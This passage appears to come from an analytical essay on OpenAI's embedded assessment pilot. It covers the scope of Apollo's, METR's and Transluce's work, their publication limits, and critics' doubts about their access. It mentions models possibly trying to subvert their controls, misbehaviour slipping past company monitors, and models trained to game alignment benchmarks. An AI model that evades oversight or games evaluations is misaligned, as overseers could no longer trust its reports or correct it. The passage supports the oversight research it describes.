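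OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Three of their projects are directly relevant to deception.

Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable. The second question is nearly a question about a text monitor's recall.

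The publication terms appear in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes Apollo's announcement at length. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

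METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. A search like this could show how much a detector misses in practice, but most published figures from real use don't include one.

Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the internal tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar problems. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and to their raw reasoning. Transluce isn't taking payment and will report which of its requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. But the agreement bars it from publishing results about internal-only models. If it found that one of these models lied often, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would learn of it from the unredacted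 report, but the public would not.

Critics think these limits are too tight. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Nightingale researchers also said that the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). An inconclusive result would still be useful if Apollo says which missing evidence made it inconclusive. But readers could wrongly take "Apollo found no subversion" to mean that there was none.

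OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations currently have no standards and that it hopes to help establish good practice. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Anthropic cites the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That pledge doesn't settle how strong auditors' evidence has to be before they call a model deceptive or honest.

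Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks are also hard to interpret, since training may only have taught the models to game them. This objection is convincing for claims about hidden beliefs and honesty, but it has less force against a count of flags or a prevalence estimate reported with its error rates, which an outside evaluator with access to the transcripts could check today.
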